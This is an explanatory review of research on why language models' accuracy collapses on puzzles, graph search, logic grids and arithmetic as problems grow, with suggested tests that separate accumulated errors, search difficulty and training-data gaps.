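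Before the full run, the researchers measured the error rate per move and found that it hardly changed as they added disks. A single move is therefore no harder in a large tower, at least for a model that has the strategy and sees the current position. When a model writes out the whole solution, the collapse probably comes from the length of the answer.

The whole system produced this result. A program tracked the disks, counted the votes and divided the task into moves, and people supplied the strategy. The result shows that a system built this way can succeed beyond the eight disks at which accuracy collapsed, but it doesn't show how far GPT-4.1 mini would get by itself.

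### Moves that voting cannot fix

Voting works only if the right reply is more common than any wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, the right reply is first to a three-vote lead only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead lowers that chance, to under 2% for a lead of ten.

Pushkin and Abbé found such moves in Checkers Jumping. They asked for one move per request and measured the error rate at every point in the solution. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. These hard moves appeared with 12 pieces a side for o4-mini, and GPT-5.2 had some with 15.

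When steps are this uneven, the average step accuracy is misleading. The puzzle with 12 pieces a side takes 168 moves. A model that is perfect on 167 of them and right 10% of the time on the remaining move has an average step accuracy of about 99.5%. If all the moves were equally hard, that average would give a 41% chance of solving the puzzle, but the real chance is 10%. A single new hard move can therefore cause a sudden collapse, even if the model is as good as before at all the other moves.

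The hard moves came from having to write out the whole board after each move, with its long rows of identical letters, rather than from the strategy. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out one red piece from a long row, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering each piece, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but they didn't test this. If it worked, the threshold size would rise with no change to the model or the puzzle.

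Their own solution, LEAD, uses the fact that a model may get a hard move right if it starts a little earlier. On its hardest move with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

LEAD first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they differ, LEAD asks it to write eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then counts votes for the next move until one move leads by three. The table shows the share of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved with each method.

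| Pieces on each side | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per request | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| One move per request, with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The voting results drop to zero at 15 pieces a side and recover to 96% at 16 because hard moves occur at some sizes and not at others. LEAD removed these drops but used many tokens. At 17 pieces a side, where the researchers also increased the number of initial votes to 70, it needed about 43 million to solve a puzzle of 323 moves.

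Different models also found different moves hard. Pushkin and Abbé take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the models and not in the puzzle, and suggest that combining several models might help. A later model may therefore make a move that an earlier one got wrong, but fail on another that the earlier one got right.

### Measuring step accuracy directly

A tester can adapt these experiments to check for accumulated errors without relying on the shape of the curve. The tester picks positions throughout a correct solution, gives the model all the correct moves up to each one, and asks for the next move. Multiplying the measured accuracies for all the steps gives the expected accuracy for the whole solution. If the model does about that well when it writes the solution in one go, accumulated errors are enough to explain the collapse. If it does much worse, it is probably doing something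 different on the whole task, such as stopping early.

The tester can then repeat the measurement with only the current position and the previous move in the prompt. If step accuracy is much higher this way, the length of the answer is causing errors, and splitting the task should help. Accuracy on each individual step also matters, because a simple vote among repeated attempts would fail if a few steps were very hard.

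Measuring the error rate per move takes many more attempts than an ordinary accuracy test. If a model makes 1,000 correct moves in a row, the 95% interval for its error rate still extends up to 0.37%. At that rate, it would complete the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without error only 39% of the time. Raising this lower limit on accuracy to 91% takes about 10,000 correct moves in a row.

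## Checking whether search is the obstacle

Small errors that add up are a poor explanation for the failures on River Crossing. Some puzzles are hard because a legal move can be wrong, and the solver may not find out until several moves later. These puzzles require *search*, which means following several possible paths and coming back from the wrong ones. In contrast, a solver that knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi only has to execute it. The finished solution doesn't show the search, so a puzzle with a short answer can still require a lot of it.

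### Lookahead on a six-node graph

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Rameshkumar and colleagues illustrate search with a graph of six numbered nodes and five one-way edges: 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3. The task is to find a path from node 5 to node 6.

Node 5 has edges to nodes 4 and 3, and neither edge indicates which node leads to the goal. The solver has to go one step further along both. Node 4 leads to node 1, and node 3 leads to node 6, so the correct first step is node 3.

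*Lookahead* is the number of rounds of search a solver needs to determine the correct next step. The *number of branches* is the number of edges leaving the start node. Both are two here.

Lookahead can stay small while the solution gets longer, because the count stops as soon as only one branch is left. Suppose the path continued from node 6 to a goal ten steps further on. The lookahead would be only three, because node 1 is a dead end and by the third round every remaining path goes through node 3. In a chain, where each node leads to just one other, the lookahead is one at any length.

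### The October 2025 study of graphs and proofs

Rameshkumar and colleagues began with NLGraph, a graph benchmark that reasoning models had nearly solved. On its hard problems, o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%. But the graphs had so many edges that the problems required almost no search, with an average lookahead of at most about 1.8.

The researchers then generated 2,220 problems of their own. Lookahead ranged from 2 to 800, and the start node had 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, with ten problems for each combination. They also made chains with no branches. Each prompt listed the edges and asked for a complete path, and one always existed. They tested R1, o3-mini and two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They also tested o3 on a few problems.

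Accuracy fell abruptly to zero for every model. The reasoning models succeeded at the largest lookaheads, up to roughly 100 to 200, but failed at smaller ones when there were more branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of the others. Ten attempts are too few to rule out occasional success, but a long run of zeros across neighbouring sizes is good evidence of a collapse.

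The researchers also turned the graphs into proofs. Each node became an invented word and each edge a sentence such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack". The model only had to name the next step in the proof. Accuracy collapsed at a much smaller lookahead, about 16 to 32.

The model only had to pick a branch, so guessing would be right 50% of the time with two branches and 25% with four, and accuracy levelled off near those values. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy, but its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens, and the researchers suspect it was guessing more often than the models that wrote out their reasoning. The earlier collapse also doesn't show that search is harder in words, because the proof prompts were much longer and used eight different sentence patterns, which made each fact harder to find.

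Output limits were not the main cause. The code returned with each response showed that R1 and o3-mini rarely reached the limit. Their token use rose with lookahead and then fell, as it did in the Apple study.

### Search, or finding an edge in a long list

Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning ability is limited. Their own control tests suggest a more specific problem.

The models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly as the chains got longer. Search can't explain this drop, because a chain has no wrong paths. When the researchers listed a chain's edges in path order, every model was nearly perfect. The path and the answer were as long as before. The only difference was that the model could read the next edge from the next entry instead of looking for it among hundreds of others.

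R1's reasoning also suggests that it had a workable search method but misread the list of edges. The researchers read 20 responses in which it wrongly reported that there was no path, all at lookaheads of 300 or more. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked a necessary edge partway along the path, and in five it missed one of the edges leaving the start node. It then followed the wrong branch correctly to its end. In another 20 responses, R1 gave an incorrect path. It invented an edge in 16 of these and overlooked one in 13.

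The study can't show how much of the collapse was caused by search itself, because several things increased at once in its graphs. The correct path was as long as the lookahead, and each wrong branch was about as long as the correct path. With a lookahead of 100, a graph therefore had at least 200 edges if it had two branches and at least 1,600 if it had 16.

Search also multiplies the number of times the model has to consult the list. If it tries 16 branches in random order, it will explore an average of 7.5 wrong branches before the right one. At a lookahead of 100, that means following about 750 edges that are not part of the answer.

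Most mistakes on those edges would be harmless, since overlooking an edge on a wrong branch only makes the model abandon that branch sooner. If the model overlooked edges at a constant rate, adding branches would barely reduce its accuracy, because the correct path would stay the same length. The earlier collapse with more branches suggests that the model found edges less reliably as the list or its own working grew, or that it stopped before trying every branch. Either problem would result from the larger search, but wouldn't mean that the model can't search.

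A solver could also avoid much of the search by working backwards from the goal, because the wrong branches all lead away from the start and it would never enter them. On the six-node graph, the only edge into node 6 comes from node 3, and one of the two edges into node 3 comes from node 5. Lookahead measures the difficulty for a solver that works forwards.

### Newer models on graphs of real citations

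In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) closed this loophole by adding false trails at both ends of the path. They built graphs from citations between scientific papers published since April 2026, then hid the descriptions of those papers in about 200,000 tokens of text. The model had to work out whether a chain of citations connected two papers, which of several papers it could reach by following citations, or how many it could reach in total.

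The tests varied the depth of the path, from 4 papers to 32, separately from the number of papers in each connected group, from 100 to 250. On the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell with depth for all eight models, while group size had a weaker and less consistent effect. On the counting questions, where the model had to explore the whole group, accuracy depended on group size rather than depth. Averaged over the three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83% to 87% at depths up to 16 and 59% at 32.

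The prompt stayed about the same length, so a longer list can't explain why accuracy fell as depth increased. But deeper questions require both more search and more steps along the correct path, so this result can't separate the effects of the two.

Some models also stopped searching too soon. At depths of 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question. Tran and Saparov then added the option "none of these papers is reachable" to multiple-choice questions that already had a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and it wrote about half as many tokens, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%. A tester should therefore count "no path" answers separately, because the model may have stopped searching before it found a path.

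### What real graphs and proofs require

Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in real data to estimate how often models would meet such problems in practice. In both a graph of Wikidata facts and 24 other graph datasets combined, about 99% of node pairs had a lookahead of 100 or less, which is within the range where the reasoning models did well.

The comparison with mathematical proofs was less favourable. In NaturalProofs, a collection of published proofs, half were longer than about 16 lines and a quarter were longer than about 32. The models' accuracy on invented proofs collapsed within that range. But the researchers used line count as a stand-in for lookahead, and the two are very different, because a mathematician can often choose the first step of a 32-line proof without foreseeing the other 31.

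The researchers also changed one line in some of these proofs and asked models to find the error. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer. It also dropped on unaltered proofs, where the right answer was that there was no error. Checking a finished proof takes little search, so these results show that length made the task harder but provide little evidence about search.

### Logic grids and the size of the search

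Logic grid puzzles can require a large search but only a short answer. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 generated puzzles of this kind. Each has a row of houses and several attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Together, clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house" allow only one arrangement, which the model has to find.

A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, because the N values of each attribute can go in any order. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 10^17 arrangements, but its answer has only 36 cells.

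Lin and colleagues also measured how much backtracking each puzzle took. They ran Z3, a standard logic solver, 32 times on each puzzle and counted its *conflicts*, the points where it reached a contradiction and had to revise an assumption. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by simple deduction, even if its grid allows many arrangements.

The table groups the puzzles by number of arrangements and shows the percentage solved. The source for the Qwen3-4B rows is *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026).

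| Model | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | Over 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1 (best of three runs) | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 97.8 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 98.4 | 71.1 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid, with a solver | 95.0 | 93.9 | 82.0 | 47.5 |

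Accuracy drops steeply when plotted against grid size. Adding a fifth house to a puzzle with five attributes multiplies the number of arrangements by 3,125. o1's accuracy declines gradually, over many powers of ten, when plotted against the number of arrangements instead.

An early version of o1 may have lost accuracy on larger puzzles because it searched less than they required. It used about 400 hidden thinking tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. Above about 30 conflicts, its token use levelled off although the puzzles needed more backtracking. These token counts don't show whether more tokens would have produced the right answer.

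Repeated attempts helped more than Lin and colleagues suggested when they called the decline a "curse of complexity" that larger models and extra attempts could hardly break. With 128 attempts, GPT-4o found the right answer at least once on 49% of the puzzles in the third group, compared with 2.5% on a single attempt. In the hardest group, the figure with 128 attempts was only 7%.

Later models also moved the boundary. According to *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), o3-mini solved 88% of the third group in the original benchmark's tests, more than o1 or R1. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B solved 48%, while Llama 3.1 405B, with about a hundred times as many parameters, solved 1.5%. Better training therefore improved accuracy on these puzzles more than extra parameters had. Skaisgiris and colleagues have since added 400 puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes, which allow up to about 10^46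 arrangements.

### Giving the search to a program

The last row of the table comes from a direct test of whether search is the obstacle. Skaisgiris and colleagues had the model translate the clues into a formal description, then passed it to a program that did all the searching. On the hardest group, the hybrid Qwen3-4B went from solving none to 47.5%.

Part of that gain may have come from needing fewer tokens. The researchers allowed only 4,096 per response, too few for much written reasoning. A version of the same model trained to reason at length scored 79% on the easiest group and zero on the two hardest, probably because it ran out of tokens.

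Accuracy still fell by half between the easiest group and the hardest, although the solver could handle every puzzle. Larger puzzles have more clues, and the model can misread any of them. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) reports the same pattern for a much smaller model coupled to Z3. Together they solved 68% of puzzles with four houses and four attributes but 22% with six of each. So search is only one reason large grids are hard.

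Irrelevant clues also make the puzzles harder. In *MultiZebraLogic*, adding them lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points at the same grid size. The number of possible arrangements stayed the same, but the model had more text to sort through.

The number of conflicts a solver runs into may also be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a language model. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compared logic formulas of similar size and form, some of which caused a solver up to 51 times as many conflicts as others. Two of three ordinary models scored higher on the formulas that were easy for the solver, by 20 and 17 points, but the third scored 32 points lower on them. In a separate test, renaming the variables and shuffling the formula cut one model's accuracy from 100% to 7% without changing the logic. The models only had to say whether each formula had a solution, so the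 study doesn't settle what happens when a reasoning model must find one.

### Problems that are hardest in the middle

Some families of problems have a hard region that depends little on their size. One example is random 3-SAT, a form of Boolean satisfiability in which each condition involves three variables. The *density* is the number of conditions per variable.

A solver soon finds a solution at low density, where there are usually many, and soon runs into a contradiction at high density, where there is usually none. The hardest problems lie near a *critical density* of about 4.26, where problems abruptly change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows this change for a standard solver and notes that it becomes sharper as the number of variables grows.

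Random graphs have a similar region. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models up to 144 variables and a random list of equal pairs, then asked whether two of the variables were equal. This amounts to asking whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. They varied the probability p that the list contained any given pair.

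With n variables, long chains begin to form when p is around 1/n, where each variable appears in about one listed pair. Nearly all the variables join into a single group when p is around ln n / (n - 1). For 144 variables, these values are 0.7% and 3.5%, or about one and five pairs per variable. At higher values of p, most variables are only a step or two apart.

Each model's errors peaked in or near this range, but at different points. DeepSeek-R1 made most of its errors near 1/n, where the connections between variables were longest, and even there it was wrong less than 3.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning did worst near the point where all the variables become connected, with an error rate above 90%.

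Zheng and colleagues attribute the V3.2 peak to the chaotic structure of problems near that point. A simpler explanation is that the model answered "no" unless the list contained the pair. Near the upper value with 144 variables, about 99% of pairs are equal but the list contains only 3.5% of them, so this rule would produce an error rate of about 95%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model's error rates at different depths fit this explanation. It was wrong on 4% of pairs in the list, 58% of those two steps apart and about 85% of those three steps apart.

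A peak in errors at a critical density differs from a collapse with problem size, because accuracy recovers on either side of the peak while the number of variables stays the same, whereas after a collapse it stays low as the problem grows. The reasoning models in this study did not collapse. At 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and GPT-5-mini had error rates of about 1% even at their worst density.

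A tester who changes the size without adjusting the density can mistake one for the other. If p stays at 5%, a graph enters the hard region at about 20 nodes and leaves it at about 91. Accuracy might fall between those sizes and then recover, so a test that stopped at 60 nodes would record a collapse.

### What a model can compute without written working

There is a theoretical reason to expect a threshold when a model has to answer immediately. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A larger problem doesn't get more layers, so a model that answers immediately can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.

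*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a way for a transformer to search a graph within this limit. Each additional layer doubles the distance over which the network can determine whether the goal is reachable. Ten more layers would increase that distance about a thousandfold, but any given network would still have a maximum.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what a transformer can do in a single pass. Six of them cover the task of deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. All six predict that a transformer of fixed size will fail as the graph grows, although some of these predictions rely on unproven conjectures. Language models did fail at this task when they had to answer without reasoning.

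But they may have failed for a different reason than the one the theories give. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers for the task, and these failed on graphs with only eight nodes, where a limit on growth should hardly matter. The transformers also struggled to learn to tell whether a single edge was in a list until the researchers gave them feedback on every edge. Failures on problems this small are more likely to come from training than from a lack of layers. The same goes for DeepSeek-V3.2's trouble with variables two steps apart, because the doubling method needs only a few layers to cover that distance.

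A model that writes out its working can get past the limit because it reads each token it has written and can continue from there, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the working. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 could tell whether a path existed in graphs of up to 128 nodes, the largest that Altabaa and colleagues tried.

However, the written working has to get longer as the problem gets harder. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model limited to a fixed number of written steps cannot do general search, because some searches will need more. The theory therefore predicts a threshold for a model that answers immediately or whose working stops getting longer. It gives no reason to expect a permanent limit at the lookahead of 100 to 200 where R1 and o3-mini failed.

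### Varying search and solution length separately

A tester can find out whether search causes a collapse by varying the amount of search, the length of the solution and the length of the input one at a time. This is fairly easy with graphs, which can be given to the model as a list of edges. The start node has one correct branch and one wrong branch that ends in a dead end. The lookahead is the number of steps the model must search along the branches to tell which is correct. If the wrong branch has four nodes, the lookahead is five, because only the correct branch continues to a fifth step. A false trail of the same length leads into the goal, so the model can't avoid the search by working backwards. The tester adds edges unconnected to these paths until the list reaches the chosen length, then shuffles it.

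| What the tester varies | Lookahead | Edges on the correct path | Edges in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Solution length | 5 | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 400 |
| List length | 5 | 20 | 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 |

If accuracy falls in the first row and holds steady in the other two, search is the obstacle. A fall in the second row points to errors that add up along the path, and a fall in the third points to trouble finding the right edge. If accuracy falls in more than one row, the steepest fall shows which change reduces accuracy most over the range tested. The tester should then repeat the hardest problems with the edges in path order. If accuracy recovers even though the wrong branch is still there, the model could handle the search but was losing its place in the list.

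Many puzzles don't allow this much control. In River Crossing, for example, the tester can't lengthen the wrong paths without changing the puzzle. The tester can instead remove most of the search by giving the model an outline of the solution and asking it to fill in the steps. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) used this method on 57 mathematics problems, with three attempts at each. Given an outline, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of the 171 attempts within the first block of reasoning, so it rarely had trouble carrying out a known plan. If a model that collapses on a puzzle succeeds once it has the outline, it was struggling to find the plan. If it still fails, the tester should go back to the checks for early stopping and accumulated errors.

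## Checking whether the boundary follows the training data

Most models in the Apple study failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, even though it takes only 11 moves and requires little search. The researchers suspected that there were too few examples of it in the models' *training distribution*, meaning the kinds and sizes of problems in the training data and how often each appears. If this explanation is right, the threshold is the size at which training examples become rare, which may be well below the size at which the computation becomes hard.

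If the boundary follows the training data, a model should get further on a famous puzzle than on an obscure one with an equally long solution. Renaming the pieces should lower the threshold even though the moves stay the same, and training on larger sizes should raise it. If small problems are rarer than large ones in the training data, the model should fail on the small ones and solve the large ones.

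Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, built a small language model that solves hard problems but fails on easy ones. It plays the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained it on a million random starting boards, each with a solution from a fixed algorithm. The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 random boards, but it failed on a board one move from solved and on one that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

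Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the training set probably had none. The model had learned a procedure that worked on well-scrambled boards and failed on others. It hadn't memorised its answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the test boards were new. The result proves that such a boundary can exist, but not that it explains the collapses in larger models, because a chatbot's training is far broader.

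### A hundred moves in one puzzle and four in another

The Apple evidence comes from comparing puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake only around move 100 in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it produced valid moves only up to about the fourth. It also solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the 11-move crossing.

Shojaee and colleagues considered whether River Crossing might be harder to search because it offers more choices at each step. They answered that this matters only for large puzzles, and that an 11-move crossing has a far smaller search space than the 255-move Tower of Hanoi on which models began to fail. The number of possible positions supports this, since six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in at most 128 ways, while eight disks have 6,561 legal arrangements on three pegs. The researchers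 concluded that larger River Crossing puzzles are probably scarce on the web, but warned that nobody can say which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data.

This is an inference, because the researchers did not examine any training data. The puzzles also differ in ways unrelated to familiarity. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas in River Crossing the solver has to check everyone on both banks after each trip against a rule that the prompt left partly unclear.

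The history of River Crossing also poses a problem for the explanation. Alcuin's medieval version already had three couples, so three pairs is a well-known size. The Apple version was unusual in using actors and agents. If unfamiliarity caused the failures at three pairs, the names are a more likely cause than the size. A tester could check this by giving the same models the puzzle with husbands and wives.

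In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the four puzzles, so they knew what was in the training data. They used puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, holding back a fifth of them for testing, and then tested the models on sizes 8 to 10. The table gives the best result for each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 | New puzzles solved at sizes 1 to 7 | Solved at sizes 8 to 10 |
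|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 549 | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 42 | 11.1% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | 2,700 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| River Crossing | 630 | 0% | 0% |

The number of examples does not explain these differences. The models solved none of the River Crossing puzzles, although there were more of them than Blocks World puzzles. Checkers Jumping had the most puzzles, but the models solved only those that started in the goal position. Mannem and colleagues attribute the differences to the puzzles' structure. To check a move in Blocks World, a model needs to look only at the top of a stack. In River Crossing, it has to check everyone, because a move can break the rule for any of them.

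These models had only 60 and 124 million parameters, and they had to write each new position without any reasoning. A large reasoning model might learn River Crossing from the same examples. The Tower of Hanoi result is weak evidence for or against either explanation, because the 42 puzzles included only six of each size.

The two models also behaved differently in Blocks World, where the same training range produced a sharp boundary only in GPT-2. T5, the better model, declined gently beyond the trained sizes, solving 84% of puzzles with eight or nine blocks and 75% with ten. GPT-2 solved between a fifth and a quarter of the new puzzles at the trained sizes and none of the larger ones.

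### Multiplication in 2023

The idea that models reuse patterns from training is older than the Apple study. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew.

To rule out a lack of training on multiplication, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with sizes up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but did badly on larger ones. The pattern was the same when they trained it on worked solutions, and when they continued training far past the point where accuracy had stopped improving, which cost $90,000 over two runs.

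They then broke each calculation into elementary steps and looked for the same chains of steps in the training data. To work out 7 × 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9, writes 3, carries 6, and then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6. Calculating 7 × 349 starts the same way, so a model trained on the smaller problem has already been trained on part of the larger one. Chains from the training data were much more common in problems the model got right than in those it got wrong.

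In a run where four-digit by two-digit problems were new to the model, 82.3% of its correct answers to them followed written working that had at least one mistake. The model can't have got those answers by carrying out its own steps faithfully. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match pieces of familiar computation and fail to combine single steps into a general method.

Familiar steps and correct answers were correlated, but some numbers may be both common in training and easy to multiply. The researchers also said that their budget had kept them from trying more data and longer training. But the sharp drop in accuracy on problem sizes outside the training data did not depend on that correlation, and it was good evidence about the models and training methods of 2023.

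Newer models can solve problems well beyond those sizes. In the tests by Raju and Netrapalli, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on multiplication did not fall to 50% until about 12 digits. The broader conclusion has held up even less well. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, in a single attempt and with no published solution to copy. The model may have built its proof from familiar steps, but it combined them in a new way, which the 2023 models mostly failed to do even in multiplication.

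### How far models get from known training sizes

Two experiments from 2025 trained small models to solve problems far larger than those in their initial training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a transformer with 14 million parameters on correct solutions to small problems. They then had the model answer slightly larger problems, added its answers to the training data, trained it again and repeated the cycle.

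In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Malach, Saremi and colleagues worked mainly with *state-space models*, which have a fixed amount of memory however long the text gets. They trained these models on worked solutions that included calls to a tool for looking up earlier text.

| Task | Largest size in the original solutions | Size reached | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits written in reverse | 16 digits | 100 digits | Self-improvement |
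| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | about 75 digits | Self-improvement |
| Copying a string | 10 characters | 120 characters | Self-improvement |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 10 by 10 digits | Self-improvement |
| Finding a path through a maze | 9 steps | 30 steps | Self-improvement |
| Addition | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | Memory tool |
| Multiplying by a one- or two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits | Memory tool |
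| Evaluating a network of and/or conditions | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes | Search tool |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 disks, 49% solved | Memory tool |

The self-improvement results support the prediction that the threshold moves when the trained sizes do. They don't show a model going far beyond its training distribution, because by the end it had trained on large problems too. The method needs the model to be right some of the time at the next size up. That was enough for reverse addition and copying, but for ordinary addition, multiplication and mazes the researchers also had to discard bad answers. On five-digit by six-digit multiplication, models were right 31% of the time on average, but when at least four out of five separately trained models agreed on an answer, it was right 93.3% of the time. Without filtering, mistakes accumulated in the training data, and accuracy on six-digit by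 six-digit multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

With tools, models can solve problems larger than those they were trained on, but the results also depend on the type of model. Malach and colleagues gave transformers the same worked solutions, but the transformers could barely handle problems larger than those in the solutions. When multiplying by a single digit, a state-space model called Mamba was always right with 1,000-digit numbers. Pythia, a transformer, was right 79% of the time with 20-digit numbers and almost never with much longer ones. A tester therefore can't work out the threshold from the training data alone.

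Mamba's progress from 8 to 12 disks, in the best of ten training runs, is larger than it looks, because the solution becomes 16 times longer, going from 255 moves to 4,095. One mistake in about 5,700 moves would be enough to lower accuracy to 49%, so accumulated small errors could explain the result without any special difficulty at unfamiliar sizes.

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, got a transformer much further by changing what it had to learn. They trained a small one from scratch on single steps of the Tower of Hanoi method and kept the unfinished steps in an external memory, so that each input stayed short. Although they left some steps out of the training data, the model solved 92% of towers with 1 to 15 disks. It needed arithmetic to keep its place in the memory, and most of its failures came from doing that arithmetic on numbers it had not seen. A version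 that avoided the arithmetic by using a stack solved towers of up to 20 disks, so the unfamiliar numbers had caused more trouble than the size of the tower.

### Reinforcement learning on harder problems

Current reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which *Faith and Fate* did not test. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reinforcement learning a model needs as problems get deeper. In each problem, the model is given facts and rules in invented words and must pick which of several conclusions follows. The depth D is the number of levels of reasoning in the proof.

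The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew in proportion to D^γ, where D is the reasoning depth. The exponent γ was 1.05 when the rules used only "if" and "then", and 2.60 when they also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training in the simplest case and about six times as much in the hardest. Training still helped at every depth the researchers tested, whereas a fixed limit in the models would have made it stop helping at some depth. Wang and colleagues concluded that failures on long chains of reasoning are not fundamental to the architecture.

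This is better evidence about training than the small fine-tuning test behind Guo and colleagues' Deterministic Horizon, because it measures how many training steps are needed at many depths. It still covers only artificial logic problems, and the power law might not hold at greater depths. If it does, each doubling of depth takes six times as many training steps, so going ten times deeper would take about 400 times as many.

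The boundary also depends on which problems are used in training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a small model entirely on generated arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Its initial training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then helped it solve problems with 15 to 20, measured by whether at least one of 128 attempts was right. Practice on problems with 7 to 10 operations, or with 17 to 20, did not produce this gain. Reinforcement learning rewards successes, so a model learns little from problems it already solves or never solves.

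In another experiment, they varied the share of the initial training data that came from a particular kind of story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When that share was zero or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skill to these stories. When it was 1%, the skill extended to problems with 20 operations, even though the training examples of that kind had only two operations each. For this model, the share that was too small lay somewhere below 1%, and a few easy examples of a setting were enough to make up for the lack of hard ones.

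Researchers disagree about how to order training problems. Wang and colleagues found that a planned progression of difficulty made training more efficient. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that going from easy to hard helped on the harder problems but weakened results across the whole range, and that an even mixture of difficulties did better on a fixed budget. A developer who trains only on large sizes could therefore raise the threshold but lose accuracy elsewhere.

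### Large swings at a constant size

All of this assumes that size is what takes a problem outside the training distribution. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models by using natural variations in simple problems*, kept the size constant and still found very large differences in accuracy. They give the number of brothers and sisters Alice has, and ask how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself.

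The researchers gave GPT-4 four versions of the problem, 60 times each, changing only the two numbers, neither of which was above seven. It was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Asking it to think carefully did not remove the differences.

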